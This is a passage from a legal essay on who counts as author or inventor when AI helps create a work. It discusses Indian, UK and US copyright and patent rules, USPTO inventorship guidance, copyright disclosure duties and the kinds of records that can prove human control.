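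*SURYAST* is a useful middle case because Sahni supplied more than a prompt but did not build the software. Managing IP's *India recognises AI as co-author of copyrighted artwork* reports that he applied to register two AI-generated pictures. The Indian office rejected the application that listed his app, RAGHAV, as the sole author, but in November 2020 it registered *SURYAST* with Sahni and RAGHAV as co-authors.

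Managing IP's *Indian Copyright Office issues withdrawal notice to AI co-author* reports that the Office soon sent Sahni a notice of withdrawal for the registration and asked him about the app's legal status. Mishra (2026), in *Who owns the machine's imagination?*, writes that the Office then removed RAGHAV as co-author, leaving Sahni as the only author. Mishra cites no order or register entry for the removal, so it is less certain than the notice.

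Under the 2026 order, RAGHAV could not be a co-author because, like DABUS, it is not a legal person. Raghav Gupta, the engineer who developed the app, would not qualify just by building it. Sahni chose the photograph, the style and its strength, and had the app make this particular picture, so he would probably be its author in India, although the U.S. Copyright Office refused to register it.

### Arrangements for a game of pool

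Section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made the "arrangements necessary" to create a computer-generated work as its author. The Act defines a computer-generated work as one with no human author and protects it for 50 years. According to the UK government, ministers in 1988 wanted people to invest in AI with confidence, and also had weather maps and statistical data in mind.

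Three years earlier, an English judge had identified a human author without such a rule. In *Express Newspapers v Liverpool Daily Post* (1985), a newspaper had used a computer to produce grids of letters for a prize competition, and rival papers copied them. The rivals argued that the grids had no human author. The judge held that the programmer was the author and the computer was only his tool, like a pen.

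*Nova v Mazooma* (2006) is the main case to apply section 9(3). It concerned Pocket Money, a coin-operated pool game designed by a Mr Jones. His program built each screen by laying stored images of the cue and balls over an image of the table. The court treated each screen as an artistic work made either by Jones or by his program. If the program made it, Jones had still undertaken the necessary arrangements, because he had devised the game's look and the rules for generating each screen, and had written the program.

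The judge also considered the player, who aimed the cue with a knob and set the strength of the shot with a button. These actions affected what appeared on the screen, but the judge held that the player had contributed nothing artistic and arranged nothing: "All he has done is to play the game."

A developer might cite *Nova* to argue that people who write prompts are no more authors than people who play a game. The UK government disagrees, saying that when a general-purpose AI system produces an image, the author will "usually" be the person who entered the prompt. This seems right for most tools. Jones had settled in advance what every screen could contain, whereas the developer of an image generator does not know that a customer will ask for a green owl. But *Nova* is limited evidence either way, because Jones both arranged the screens and designed their appearance, so the judge did not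 have to decide what happens when different people do those things.

### Original, but with no author

Section 9(3) also conflicts with the test for originality. It covers only original literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, and British courts now judge originality by a standard inherited from EU law, which requires the author's "personal touch". The Court of Appeal applied that standard in *THJ v Sheridan* (2023). But a computer-generated work by definition has no human author whose personal touch could make it original.

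*Nova* does not resolve this, because the judge decided it before British courts adopted the current standard. The UK government thinks a court is unlikely to hold that section 9(3) can never apply, since Parliament plainly meant it to have some effect. A British judge could follow the Indian Registrar and look for creativity in the picture alone. That would give the section some effect, but it would be hard to reconcile with a standard that refers to the author's personality.

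The definition also means, oddly, that someone whose prompts contain no creative choices can claim authorship under section 9(3), if the section works at all, while someone whose prompts contain enough of them is an ordinary author and does not need it. So a British court might not have to decide whether Jason Allen's 624 prompts were creative before recognising him as the author, though the answer would affect how long his copyright lasted.

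### One poster and four claimants

Suppose that Asha, who works for a tea company in India, types "a tiger drinking tea on a night train" into a design website. The website sends her words to a model that another company trained, and she uses the first picture as a poster. Four parties could say they caused it:

| Claimant | Basis of the claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It trained the model | It did nothing for this poster in particular |
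| Operator | It runs the website that produced the picture | It does the same for every customer |
| Employer | It wanted a poster and paid for the account | It left the rest to Asha |
| Asha | She chose the subject and started the process | She contributed eight words |

If any of the four had not acted, this poster would not exist, so a court can't choose between them on causation alone. It also needs the Registrar's requirement of a close connection to this work, which favours Asha. Her employer would probably own the copyright anyway, because Indian law makes an employer the first owner of work done in the course of employment unless the two have agreed otherwise.

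A few changes to the facts could produce a different author:

| Changed fact | Likely author |
|---|---|
| Asha's manager wrote the prompt and she only pasted it in | The manager |
| The operator's designer had drawn the tiger and the train and written the rules for combining them, and Asha pressed a button | The designer, as in *Nova* |
| A colleague chose the photographs and set up a program that makes a new poster every night | The colleague, whose role resembles Thaler's |
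| The developer had trained the model on the tea company's old posters | Still Asha, unless the developer also planned this poster |

The useful evidence would be account records, employment contracts, and any instructions the website added to Asha's prompt. The court would need the prompt mainly to find out who wrote it. It would have to decide whether eight words determined the tiger's expression only if it read a requirement of creative control into the Act.

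### Certainty, and rights without creativity

The best argument for these laws is that they give the picture an owner. A rule based on causation can fill the "black hole" Allen complains about. The Indian Registrar also stressed that anyone who wants to use a registered work needs to know who can license it. Asha's poster suggests the rule is less certain than it sounds, but it gives a quick answer in the common case of one person using one tool for themselves.

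The law also sometimes gives rights to people who created nothing. In Britain, the producer of a sound recording gets a copyright whether it captures a symphony or birdsong. That copyright rewards investment, and the UK government doubts that AI pictures need a similar reward, because each one costs so little to make. Someone who generates 10,000 pictures overnight could claim 10,000 copyrights. The government adds that the United States and China attract more AI investment without a special rule for computer-generated works, but this is weak evidence because investment depends on many other things.

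It is also hard to set the scope of the right under these laws. Kent Keirsey's US copyright registration for his cheese picture covers only his arrangement of it, so others can copy the cheese itself. A court that has never asked what a person contributed cannot limit their right on that basis.

The UK government consulted on whether to keep section 9(3) and reported in March 2026. Fewer than half of all respondents answered the questions about it. Of those who answered in the online survey, 78% opposed keeping the protection. However, 41% of those who answered about their own organisations expected its removal to do them some harm, and the most common written concern was confusion. OpenAI said removal would not affect it because it does not claim copyright in what its systems generate.

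The government found little evidence that anyone relies on the protection and proposed removing it unless evidence of its value emerges. It would keep ordinary copyright for works that people create with AI's help, and AI-generated music and video could still qualify as sound recordings and films. In a House of Commons letter dated 13 October, *AI and copyright* (2026), committee chair Caroline Dinenage told the minister that the government had not yet said what regulatory action it would take, and asked which department was now responsible. Section 9(3) remained in force in early December.

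## Patents: who conceived the invention

A patent lets its owner stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the application. Unlike copyright, it protects an idea, provided the idea is specific and workable. American patent law therefore identifies the inventor by conception. The Congressional Research Service describes conception as forming a complete mental idea of a particular new invention, which skilled people in the field could put into practice without excessive experimentation.

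The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for American patent cases, requires a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or research plan, such as deciding to look for a malaria drug, isn't enough. Someone who has a particular molecule in mind, knows how to make it and intends it for malaria has probably conceived an invention.

Lawyers call making and testing the invention "reduction to practice", and the inventor can leave that to others. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), a drug company's scientists had thought of using the compound AZT against HIV, and government scientists ran tests showing that it worked on the virus in human cells. For five of the six patents in dispute, the Federal Circuit held that the company's scientists had completed the conception before they learned the results, so the government scientists were not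 joint inventors.

In patent law, the inventor is the person with a definite enough idea, not the people who carry it out. Having an AI system run the tests therefore doesn't put a patent at risk, but having it suggest the molecule might. Copyright's test of expressive control works almost the opposite way, so the builder with the thumbnail sketch, who had the idea for the floor plan, was not an author of the drawings.

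Every patent ends with numbered claims, which define what the owner can stop others from doing. One claim might cover a molecule and another its use against malaria. Different people may have conceived different claims, so courts and examiners look at each claim separately.

### The DABUS applications

Stephen Thaler applied for patents as well as copyrights. He named his AI system DABUS as the only inventor of a food container and a flashing light. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) refused the applications in April 2020, and the Federal Circuit agreed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the court held that this word means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. Foley & Lardner (2022) points out that the court didn't discuss conception, although the earlier decisions against Thaler had relied on it. The court also said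 it was not deciding whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help.

The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in December 2023. Managing IP's *AI can't invent, UK Supreme Court rules* quotes Lord Kitchin's summary that "an inventor must be a natural person". Lord Justice Birss had dissented in the court below, reasoning that Thaler had met his obligations by naming whoever he believed was the inventor. An appeal board of the European Patent Office and Australia's Full Federal Court had already ruled against Thaler. Germany's Federal Court of Justice also required a human inventor, but in 2024 it let Thaler name himself and add that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. In 2021, South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office does not examine whether applications deserve a patent.

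### A significant contribution to every claim

*Thaler v. Vidal* settled who can be an inventor but not how much an inventor has to do. The USPTO first addressed that in February 2024 by borrowing a test for joint inventors from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998). Under the *Pannu* factors, each joint inventor must:

1. contribute significantly to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention;
2. make a contribution whose quality is not insignificant, measured against the whole invention;
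3. do more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the art to the real inventors.

Someone who fails any of these is not an inventor. Reduction to practice is included for unpredictable fields such as chemistry and biology, where a scientist may have no definite idea of the invention until an experiment succeeds. Ordinary testing of someone else's idea still doesn't make a person an inventor.

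Courts use the factors to compare people with each other. In its USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), the agency extended them to one person working with an AI system. A human had to contribute significantly to every claim, and examiners were to reject any claim that failed. The guidance included five principles:

- Using AI does not disqualify a person from being an inventor.
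- Giving an AI system a problem is not enough, but designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution might be.
- Recognising that an output is valuable is not necessarily enough. Improving the output significantly may be, and so may a successful experiment with it.
- Designing, building or training an AI system to solve a specific problem may be enough.
- Owning or overseeing an AI system is not enough by itself.

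The last principle draws on *In re VerHoef* (2018). VerHoef was making a harness to help his dog walk and needed a way to connect it to the dog's toes, and a vet named Lamb suggested one. VerHoef argued that he was the sole inventor because he had kept "intellectual domination" over the project, but the Federal Circuit held that Lamb was an inventor too. Being in charge of a project therefore doesn't make someone the inventor of a solution that another person supplied.

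The law blog Filewrapper reports that many practitioners criticised the USPTO's 2024 approach for applying a test designed for several human inventors. The criticism is doctrinally fair, because the *Pannu* factors help divide credit among people who can all receive it. But the USPTO needed some way to discount anything the machine contributed, and the closest existing test was the one for shared work.

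### AI as laboratory equipment

On 28 November 2025 the USPTO, under a new director, John Squires, withdrew all of the earlier guidance. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal’s Approach* (2025) links the change to a presidential order to review the previous administration's policies and promote American leadership in AI.

The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) limits the *Pannu* factors to cases with more than one human contributor. An AI system is not a person, so someone who works alone with one has no joint inventor. The guidance compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. They may "provide services and generate ideas", but they remain tools of the person who conceived the invention. To qualify as an inventor, a person must meet the traditional test of conception, with no special standard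 for AI-assisted inventions.

Lawyers disagree about how much this changed. Foley Hoag's *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance On Inventorship For AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) describes a lower threshold, under which choosing or interpreting an AI system's output may now be enough for inventorship. Rich and Borella (2025) compare the change to a "point of emphasis" in sport, where officials enforce the same rules differently. Their reading of the legal standard is better, because both versions of the guidance rely on the same Federal Circuit cases and the new one mentions no lower threshold. Foley Hoag also says the new guidance requires a "significant contribution", but the USPTO kept that wording only for joint inventors.

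As written, the new standard is stricter for someone working alone. That person must have known "all the limitations of the claimed invention", meaning every feature the claim requires. If VerHoef had got the toe connection from a chatbot, he would probably have qualified as the sole inventor under the 2024 guidance, because the rest of the harness was a significant contribution. Under the 2025 guidance, he would need to have conceived the whole harness, including the part the chatbot suggested. He could meet that test only if taking an idea from a tool counts as conceiving it.

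In practice, an examiner is unlikely to ask who conceived the invention. Vorys' *AI, Inventorship, and the USPTO's New Guidance* tells clients that the agency will not challenge human inventorship as long as the application properly names a human. *USPTO's "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" Policy* (Crouch, 2025) objects that this in effect repudiates *Thaler v. Vidal*, because an applicant need only find someone close to the invention who is willing to sign the inventor's oath. Crouch also criticises the 2024 approach for allowing patents without complete human inventorship, but says it at least gave the agency a standard to consider.

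Crouch describes the presumption in favour of the named inventor as part of the new policy, but the 2024 guidance contained it too. In 2024 the USPTO also told examiners to evaluate the evidence carefully and reminded them that they could request more. It reminded applicants to disclose evidence that an AI system had made a named inventor's supposed contribution. The 2025 guidance keeps the presumption but leaves out these instructions and reminders. The general duty of candour still forbids applicants to hide what they know, so Crouch's phrase fits examiners better than applicants.

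### Five hundred compounds

Suppose a chemist asks an AI model for compounds that block an enzyme the malaria parasite needs. The model returns 500. She makes 20 of them, runs a standard test, and finds that one works. She then applies for a patent on that compound.

Under the 2024 guidance, the chemist had a weak case. Her request only presented a problem, and a standard test normally counts as reduction to practice rather than conception. Her best argument was that chemistry is unpredictable, so her successful experiment completed the conception. The USPTO cited *Dana-Farber v. Ono* (2020), in which a scientist found a biological sequence with an automated search tool and then identified several kinds of tumour that expressed a particular protein. The Federal Circuit held that he was a joint inventor, but he had used the search result to learn something further about tumours, whereas the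 chemist only checked the model's answers.

Her reasons for choosing those 20 compounds could help show whether she conceived the invention. If only one of the 500 works, a random choice of 20 would include it 4% of the time (20 ÷ 500), so her success alone proves little. If she picked the 20 because they shared a structure that she expected to fit the enzyme, she had a hypothesis of her own, though perhaps not a definite idea of the compound that worked.

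Under the 2025 guidance, the answer depends on when she had a definite idea of the compound and where that idea came from. Before the request, she had only a goal. When the list arrived, she had 500 structures but didn't know which would work. After the test, she knew the structure and its effect, so she could describe the invention completely. But she had learned the structure from the model. If a colleague had designed it for her, the colleague would very likely be an inventor.

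The USPTO relies on the U.S. Supreme Court's 1853 decision about Samuel Morse's telegraph, which allowed an inventor to take information from books or conversations with experts. Morse combined what he learned into something new, but the chemist found her molecule already complete on the list. The guidance doesn't explain whether finding it that way still counts as using a tool.

Changing what she did gives different results:

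| What the chemist did | 2024 guidance | 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that the compound blocks the enzyme, as she had requested | Probably not enough | Unclear |
| Noticed that the compound also kills a fungus, which nobody had asked about | Probably an inventor of the antifungal use, with a weaker claim to the compound | Probably the same |
| Changed the molecule so that the body breaks it down more slowly | Probably an inventor of the new molecule, if the change was significant | Probably an inventor of the new molecule |
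| Built and trained the model to find blockers of this enzyme | Possibly an inventor | Unclear, since she still did not know which molecule it would produce |

She has the best chance of relying on recognition with the fungus, because she connected the compound to its use. Foley Hoag gives a similar example of a scientist who spots an unexpected use for one of several AI-generated solutions, and thinks this may be enough under the new guidance. Her claim to the modified molecule is also strong, but it would not extend to the original.

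Foley Hoag also thinks that people who customise a model and interpret its results may now qualify as inventors more easily. The text of the 2025 guidance gives this view little support. The USPTO withdrew the principle that expressly helped model builders, and training a model to search for a molecule looks more like a research plan than an idea of the molecule. If the chemist built the model and a colleague chose and tested the compounds, the *Pannu* factors would apply under either guidance, because both are people.

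A more specific prompt could also help show that a human conceived the invention. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises advice from the law firm Nixon Peabody. In one example, a scientist gives an AI system genetic data from patients with a particular cancer and tells it to find genes that meet stated conditions. That prompt is better evidence of human conception than a request for possible treatments based on all available cancer data. With a vague request, the scientist would need to show creative selection or testing afterwards.

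### When the machine has the idea

As AI systems produce more of the solution unaided, there may be inventions that no person conceived. Patent lawyers disagreed about this before the first guidance appeared. The American Intellectual Property Law Association told the USPTO that the "core inventive concepts and decisions" remain with humans. In the same consultation, the International Federation of Intellectual Property Attorneys said that AI was becoming able to make patentable contributions when a human had only directed it towards a problem. The American association's view is harder to defend now than it was in 2023, because newer systems can choose an approach, carry it out and evaluate the result.

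One reply is that a person can still conceive the invention by recognising and appreciating what the machine produced. This has some basis in American case law, which holds that an "unrecognized accidental creation" is not a conception. A chemist who makes a valuable substance without noticing it has therefore not yet invented it, and the first person to appreciate the substance might be its inventor. A commenter on IPWatchdog's news report adds that the Patent Act covers anyone who "invents or discovers" something new and useful, and suggests that the USPTO could treat a person who reads an AI system's output as a discoverer.

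But under the cases on accidental inventions, recognition is necessary but not sufficient for conception. Those cases mostly concern scientists who had produced the substance through their own work and needed to show when they understood what they had, just as the mistake in *Alfred Bell* was the copyist's own. In *Solvay v. Honeywell* (2010), the Federal Circuit held that taking someone else's invention and appreciating it did not amount to conception.

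The law on plants also counts against the reply. A person who finds a new plant variety, appreciates that it is unique and reproduces it is not entitled to a plant patent unless they also contributed to its creation. The USPTO repeats this rule in both guidances and applies it to plants that people develop with AI. Plant patents have their own statute, so the rule doesn't decide the chemist's case, but it would be odd if appreciation were enough to patent a molecule but not a plant.

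The argument from recognition is therefore strongest when seeing the value of the result takes some insight, as with the fungus. It is less convincing if the model ranks the 500 compounds, explains why the first should work and recommends the test, because any competent chemist could then see the result's value. The 2024 guidance cast the most doubt on recognition in that situation.

If nobody conceived an invention, it can't have a valid American patent. Anyone could use it once it became public, unless another patent prevented that, so a company might prefer to keep it secret. In 2024 the USPTO defended the requirement of a human contribution, arguing that patents exist to encourage human ingenuity and that patents on machine-made inventions could hinder later human inventors. In *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, Garg and Chagoya Cortés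 (2026) cite a resolution in which AIPPI, an international association of intellectual property lawyers, took the opposing view that AI-made inventions should be patentable even without enough human contribution. That would also reward spending on making and testing a compound, which can be very large for a drug, but it would mean abandoning the requirement that a human conceive the invention.

### A railing patent with a missing inventor

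The USPTO's guidance binds its examiners but not the courts. In May 2026, IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* called the Federal Circuit's likely view an open question, and according to 商傳媒, judges had still not addressed the guidance by November. Rich and Borella warn that a patent could be invalid if it names the wrong inventor, or unenforceable if someone intentionally misrepresented who the inventor was. A company accused of infringing a patent therefore has good reason to question who conceived the invention. Rich and Borella expect challengers to examine whether the inventor had a definite idea or only a goal that the AI system met.

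The Federal Circuit made such a challenge more dangerous for patent owners in *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, decided on 2 April 2026. Fortress Iron had designed railing panels with a Chinese company. WilmerHale's *Federal Circuit Patent Watch* (2026) reports that four people conceived the final design, two of them employees of the Chinese company. The patent omitted a joint inventor, and Fortress could not correct the error. The court held that a patent is invalid if it lists the wrong inventors and the owner cannot lawfully correct the list.

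Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* applies this to a patent that names human inventors but turns out to cover an invention conceived entirely by an AI system. Fortress might have saved its patent by finding the missing inventor, but this patent's owner would have no human to add. The law firm's conclusion seems right if every claim came from the AI system.

The law is less clear when a machine conceived only one of a patent's claims. According to 商傳媒, Nixon Peabody warns that such a claim could be a "poison pill" that invalidates the others. But *Fortress Iron* concerned an omitted human inventor. An AI system is not legally an inventor, so a patent that leaves it out has not omitted one, and a court could strike down only the claim the machine conceived. The USPTO's 2024 guidance supported both views. Under it, inventorship was improper in any patent containing such a claim, but examiners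 were to reject only the claims to which no human had significantly contributed.

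## How human control is declared and proved

Patent examiners usually accept the inventor named on the form. The Copyright Office also relies on what applicants tell it. The Chinese, Italian and Czech courts looked into how pictures were made only after someone had sued. In the United States, an applicant has to state on a form how the work was made, and a false statement can undermine a lawsuit years later.

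### What an applicant has to disclose

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), which took effect on 16 March 2023, requires applicants to disclose AI-generated content and briefly explain what the human author contributed. The Office relies on section 409(10) of the Copyright Act, which lets it ask for information about how a work was made or whether its copyright exists. This kind of disclosure dates back to at least 1909, when application forms had spaces for separating new material from old, according to the Office's brief against Jason Allen.

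Applicants to the U.S. Copyright Office need not disclose AI material that is *de minimis*, meaning too slight to matter. Two officials, Robert Kasunic and Erik Bertin, explained the test in a June 2023 webinar, transcribed as *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*. They said applicants should imagine that a human had made the AI material, and must disclose it if it would then qualify for copyright by itself.

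A novelist who gets plot ideas from AI but writes every word herself has nothing to disclose, and neither do television producers who use AI to blur faces and number plates. An artist who draws a car and a deer and has AI add a forest must disclose that AI made the forest. A children's author who uses six or seven pairs of rhyming lines from AI must disclose them too. Copyright requires so little creativity that even small AI contributions can require disclosure. The officials refused to set a threshold in words or pixels, which is consistent with the law but leaves applicants to answer a legal question themselves.

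Some applicants can avoid the question by registering their own work before AI changes it. If an author writes a book in Spanish and has AI translate it, the officials advise registering the Spanish version. Anyone who copies the English translation also copies the Spanish original, so the author can still sue.

### From the form to the Review Board

An application for a work with AI material goes through these steps:

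1. The applicant uses the Standard Application, because the Office's other forms have no fields for excluding AI material.
2. The applicant names the human author and describes that person's contribution under "Author Created". The AI system and its developer do not belong there.
3. Under "Material Excluded", the applicant disclaims the AI material. "Some text generated by AI" is enough. Under "New Material Included", the applicant identifies what the claim covers.
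4. The applicant submits the whole work, including the AI parts.
5. The examiner registers the claim, refuses it, or writes to the applicant with questions. Applicants who don't know what to disclaim can simply state that the work contains AI material and wait for the examiner to contact them.
6. After a refusal, the applicant can ask the Office and then its Review Board to reconsider.

IPKat's *Why the US Copyright Office's AI Copyrightability Report is dysfunctional* (2025) asks whether artists must now log every use of AI, when many creative programs offer it at the press of a button. The form doesn't require that. Kasunic promised that the Office would never demand a detailed spreadsheet, and Bertin compared the disclaimer to a flag on the registration. But the children's author's certificate would show only that AI wrote some of the rhymes, not which ones, so a court might have to find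 out later.

Examiners can ask for much more than the form does. Allen's examiner asked him for the Midjourney picture he had accepted, the version after his own edits, and his prompts, which he withheld. Allen supplied the Midjourney picture, which let the examiner see what he had changed. He also mentioned extra settings without specifying them.

He probably can't fill these gaps in his current lawsuit, because the court considers only the evidence the Office had. A refused applicant can also sue someone who copies the work for infringement, and could offer new evidence of authorship in that suit.

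### When a certificate fails

A registration certificate creates a legal presumption that the copyright is valid and the facts stated on the certificate are true, provided the owner registered the work within five years of publishing it. The presumption does not cover material the applicant excluded. In Kasunic's view, an applicant also cannot rely on it for AI material they should have excluded, even if the rest of the registration survives.

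Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, a court can disregard a certificate with inaccurate information only if two conditions hold:

- The applicant knew that the information was inaccurate.
- The Office would have refused registration if it had known the truth.

Winston & Strawn's *What You Don't Actually, Subjectively Know Can't Hurt You* explains that the court must ask the Office the second question.

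The first condition was at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Unicolors, Inc. v. H&M Hennes & Mauritz, L.P.* (2022). Unicolors had registered 31 fabric designs on one application, although the rules allowed this only if it had published them together. When it sued H&M for copying, H&M challenged the registration certificate. Unicolors knew that it had offered some designs only to certain customers, but said it had not known that this broke the rule. The Court held that a mistake about the law excuses an applicant just as a mistake about the facts does. IP Update's *After Supreme Court Remand, Copyright Infringement Claims Upheld* reports that the Ninth Circuit then upheld the verdict against H&M and sent back only the question of damages.

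The Court added that deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge, and that judges may consider how complicated the rule is and how much experience the applicant has. A first-time author who has never heard of the disclosure duty is therefore fairly safe, unlike a film studio with copyright lawyers. Kasunic thought courts were unlikely to find a knowing inaccuracy in applications from before the March 2023 guidance. The longer the duty is in force, the harder it becomes for applicants to claim they didn't know about it.

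The second condition is harder to apply to AI. Suppose an illustrator knows the rule but claims all the artwork in a book, although AI painted the backgrounds. She can argue that the Office would not have refused her if it had known the truth, because it would have registered her own drawings if she had disclaimed the backgrounds. A copier can reply that the Office refuses applicants who won't disclaim, as it refused Allen. The copier can also cite *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), in which a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude someone else's work. The copier seems to have the better argument, since the application the illustrator actually filed claimed too much.

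If she lost the certificate, she would still have the copyright in her drawings. She could register them again, but she normally couldn't recover statutory damages or legal fees for copying that began before the new registration. Statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of the owner's actual loss, are often the main reason a small claim is worth bringing.

She could avoid most of this by adding the disclaimer through a supplementary registration before a dispute arises. The original entry stays on the register with its own date. If the Office discovers the omission first, it may cancel the registration.

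### From fewer than 100 claims to thousands of registrations

In June 2023, Kasunic said the Office had received fewer than 100 claims for works known to include AI-generated content. By January 2025 it had registered "hundreds" of such works. The law firm Reed Smith puts the number of registrations with AI disclaimers at over a thousand by May 2025. In January 2026 the government put the figure at "thousands" in its brief in Allen's case, but the report it cited has only the earlier figure of "hundreds".

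The number has clearly grown, but these figures don't all measure the same thing. The first covers applications, and the others cover registrations, which the Office and Reed Smith describe slightly differently.

They are also small beside the roughly half a million applications the Office receives each year, or about 1.4 million between the March 2023 guidance and the January 2026 brief. Even if "thousands" meant 10,000, that would be about 0.7% of the total. People use AI far more than that in some fields. *AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) cites one estimate that AI writes about half of all new software code, and Google's report that AI generates 75% of its new code.

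Software is not typical of what people register, so the comparison doesn't prove that applicants are hiding anything. Many people who use AI may never apply, or may use it only in ways that are *de minimis*. Others may leave the field blank because they don't know the rule or don't want a narrower certificate. The Office's totals don't distinguish between these explanations, or show how many applications it refused or how much the human authors did. To measure compliance, a researcher would have to sample registered works, find out independently how people made them, and compare the findings with the forms.

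Publicity alerted the Office to the best-known omissions, which were in the applications for *Zarya of the Dawn* and Allen's picture. An applicant who leaves the disclaimer field blank for an obscure picture runs much less risk of discovery.

### What each kind of record can prove

If someone challenges a claim, the maker needs evidence of particular decisions. Some records are much better at showing these than others.

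| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Final prompt | What the user asked for at the end | How the user arrived at it, and which details the model chose |
| Full session log | The order of prompts, settings and results | Any work outside the program |
| Intermediate versions | What changed from one version to the next | Whether a person or the software decided on the change |
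| Time-lapse video | Where each edit went and in what order | What happened before the recording began |
| Later reconstruction | That the method can produce a similar picture | Whether the maker really used it |
| Signed content credentials | Which program handled the file, and that nobody has altered the signed record | Who made the creative decisions |
| Provenance record kept by the tool | Which models, reference images and settings the user chose | What the user wanted them to achieve |

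A full session log and the intermediate versions are probably the strongest combination of evidence. Together they can show that a user noticed a fault, asked for a specific change and got it.

Content credentials follow a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A program that supports the standard lists what it did to a file, such as generating or cropping an image. It then calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the file does, and signs the list and the hash with a digital key. Anyone can later check whether the file or the list has changed since it was signed. But the signature doesn't guarantee that the list was complete, and a website that strips hidden data from uploaded pictures will remove both the list and the signature.

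Invoke, the company behind *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, offers a tool called Provenance Records, which by default stores the models, reference images and settings in the hidden data of every picture a user generates. These records could help someone like Feng, the designer in Zhangjiagang who couldn't produce his original records, though they wouldn't show why he preferred one chair to another.

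The outcomes of the known cases depended partly on evidence of this kind:

| Case | Main evidence of the process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *A Single Piece of American Cheese* | Time-lapse video and explanation | Registered after a refusal |
| *Zarya of the Dawn* | The artist's account of how she made it | Registered in part |
| *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* | General description of the prompts, and the generated picture | Refused |
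| *SURYAST* | Photograph, style image and strength setting | Refused |
| *Li v. Liu*, Beijing | Prompts and settings at each step | Protected |
| Butterfly chairs, Zhangjiagang | Published prompts without the original record | Not protected |
| Cat pendant, Beijing | Later simulation | Not protected |
| Italian brainrot, Genoa | Reconstructed session with six prompts | Injunction refused |
| Business contract, Prague | The claimant's own statement | Not protected |

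Step-by-step records helped in Beijing and in the cheese case, and reconstructions failed both times. But good records can only prove what a person did, which may not be enough. Ankit Sahni told the Copyright Office exactly what he had put into *SURYAST* and still lost, because the Office thought his choices too minor.

Artists need to write only one sentence on the American form, so they may see no reason to keep a log. Detailed evidence becomes important only after a refusal or a lawsuit, when it may be too late to create it.

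### Detectors, staged records and token edits

The Office could check applications with an AI detector, a program that estimates whether a machine made a text or picture. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 applications contain undisclosed AI material, and a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,000. It would flag 900 applications correctly and 450 wrongly, so a third of its flags would be false. Even a perfect detector would not settle who controlled the result. The Office registered the arrangement of the cheese picture, although such a detector would identify every part of the picture as AI-generated.

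Friedmann proposes that AI companies give the Office a database of their outputs so it can compare them with applications. This would catch people who submit a generated picture unchanged and help show what others added to theirs. But it would miss pictures from models that people run on their own computers, and storing every customer's output would raise privacy problems.

Records can also be accurate but staged. Kent Keirsey documented each step of the cheese picture because he was testing what the Office would accept. This was honest, since he really made the edits. A dishonest applicant could generate a finished picture, work out a series of edits that leads to it, and record those. An AI agent could even do the editing, because a screen recording shows the cursor but not who moved it.

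A company doesn't need to fake human control if a little real work is enough for copyright. The Berkman Klein Center (2023) quotes its director Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, as predicting that human tweaks with a real "aesthetic impact" would probably earn a copyright in the whole work. In Harvard Law School's *Copyright law struggling to parse AI's ascendancy*, an account of a 2026 panel, she argues that the problem is older than AI, since the Copyright Office had long accepted works made by people and machines together, such as security camera footage and property photographs, "without really requiring the human to do much". Blaszczyk similarly expects the distinction between human and machine authorship to become "practically symbolic".

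Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies that use AI to write most of their software are documenting their engineers' contributions and keeping people involved in high-value projects. Some of this may be what the law is meant to encourage. An engineer who designs a program's structure has contributed more than one who renames a few variables so that the company can claim human authorship.

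In principle, a company in the United States gains little from token edits, because its copyright covers only those edits. Tushnet's prediction about "the work as a whole" goes further than the Office's position. In practice, a company can hold a certificate for a picture with the disclaimer "some artwork generated by AI". A small business that receives a threatening letter can't tell which parts of the picture it may copy, and it may pay for a licence instead of hiring a lawyer to find out.

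Guan (2026) proposes dividing the human role into conception, orchestration, curation and inscription, each with supporting records. Applicants could then tell examiners more precisely what they did, but the Office gives little credit for ideas or for picking a favourite, however well documented. At the Harvard panel, Jessica Silbey of Boston University predicted that the Office, which she called understaffed, would eventually ask for more detail in disclaimers. Asking which parts AI made would help the small business more than raising the threshold, but it would also require the record-keeping that Kasunic promised applicants they could avoid.

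## When human involvement in an automated decision counts as meaningful

A company that wants copyright in a picture has a reason to exaggerate a person's part in making it. A company that uses software to refuse loans or suspend workers has a similar reason to exaggerate its employees' part in those decisions, because European law restricts decisions that software makes alone. More is at stake for the people affected by these decisions, since drivers can lose their income after a token review, while a small business may have to pay a licence fee to use a picture that someone barely edited.

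### Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data and has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice listed three conditions for the right in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023):

1. There is a decision about the person.
2. It is "based solely on automated processing".
3. It has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

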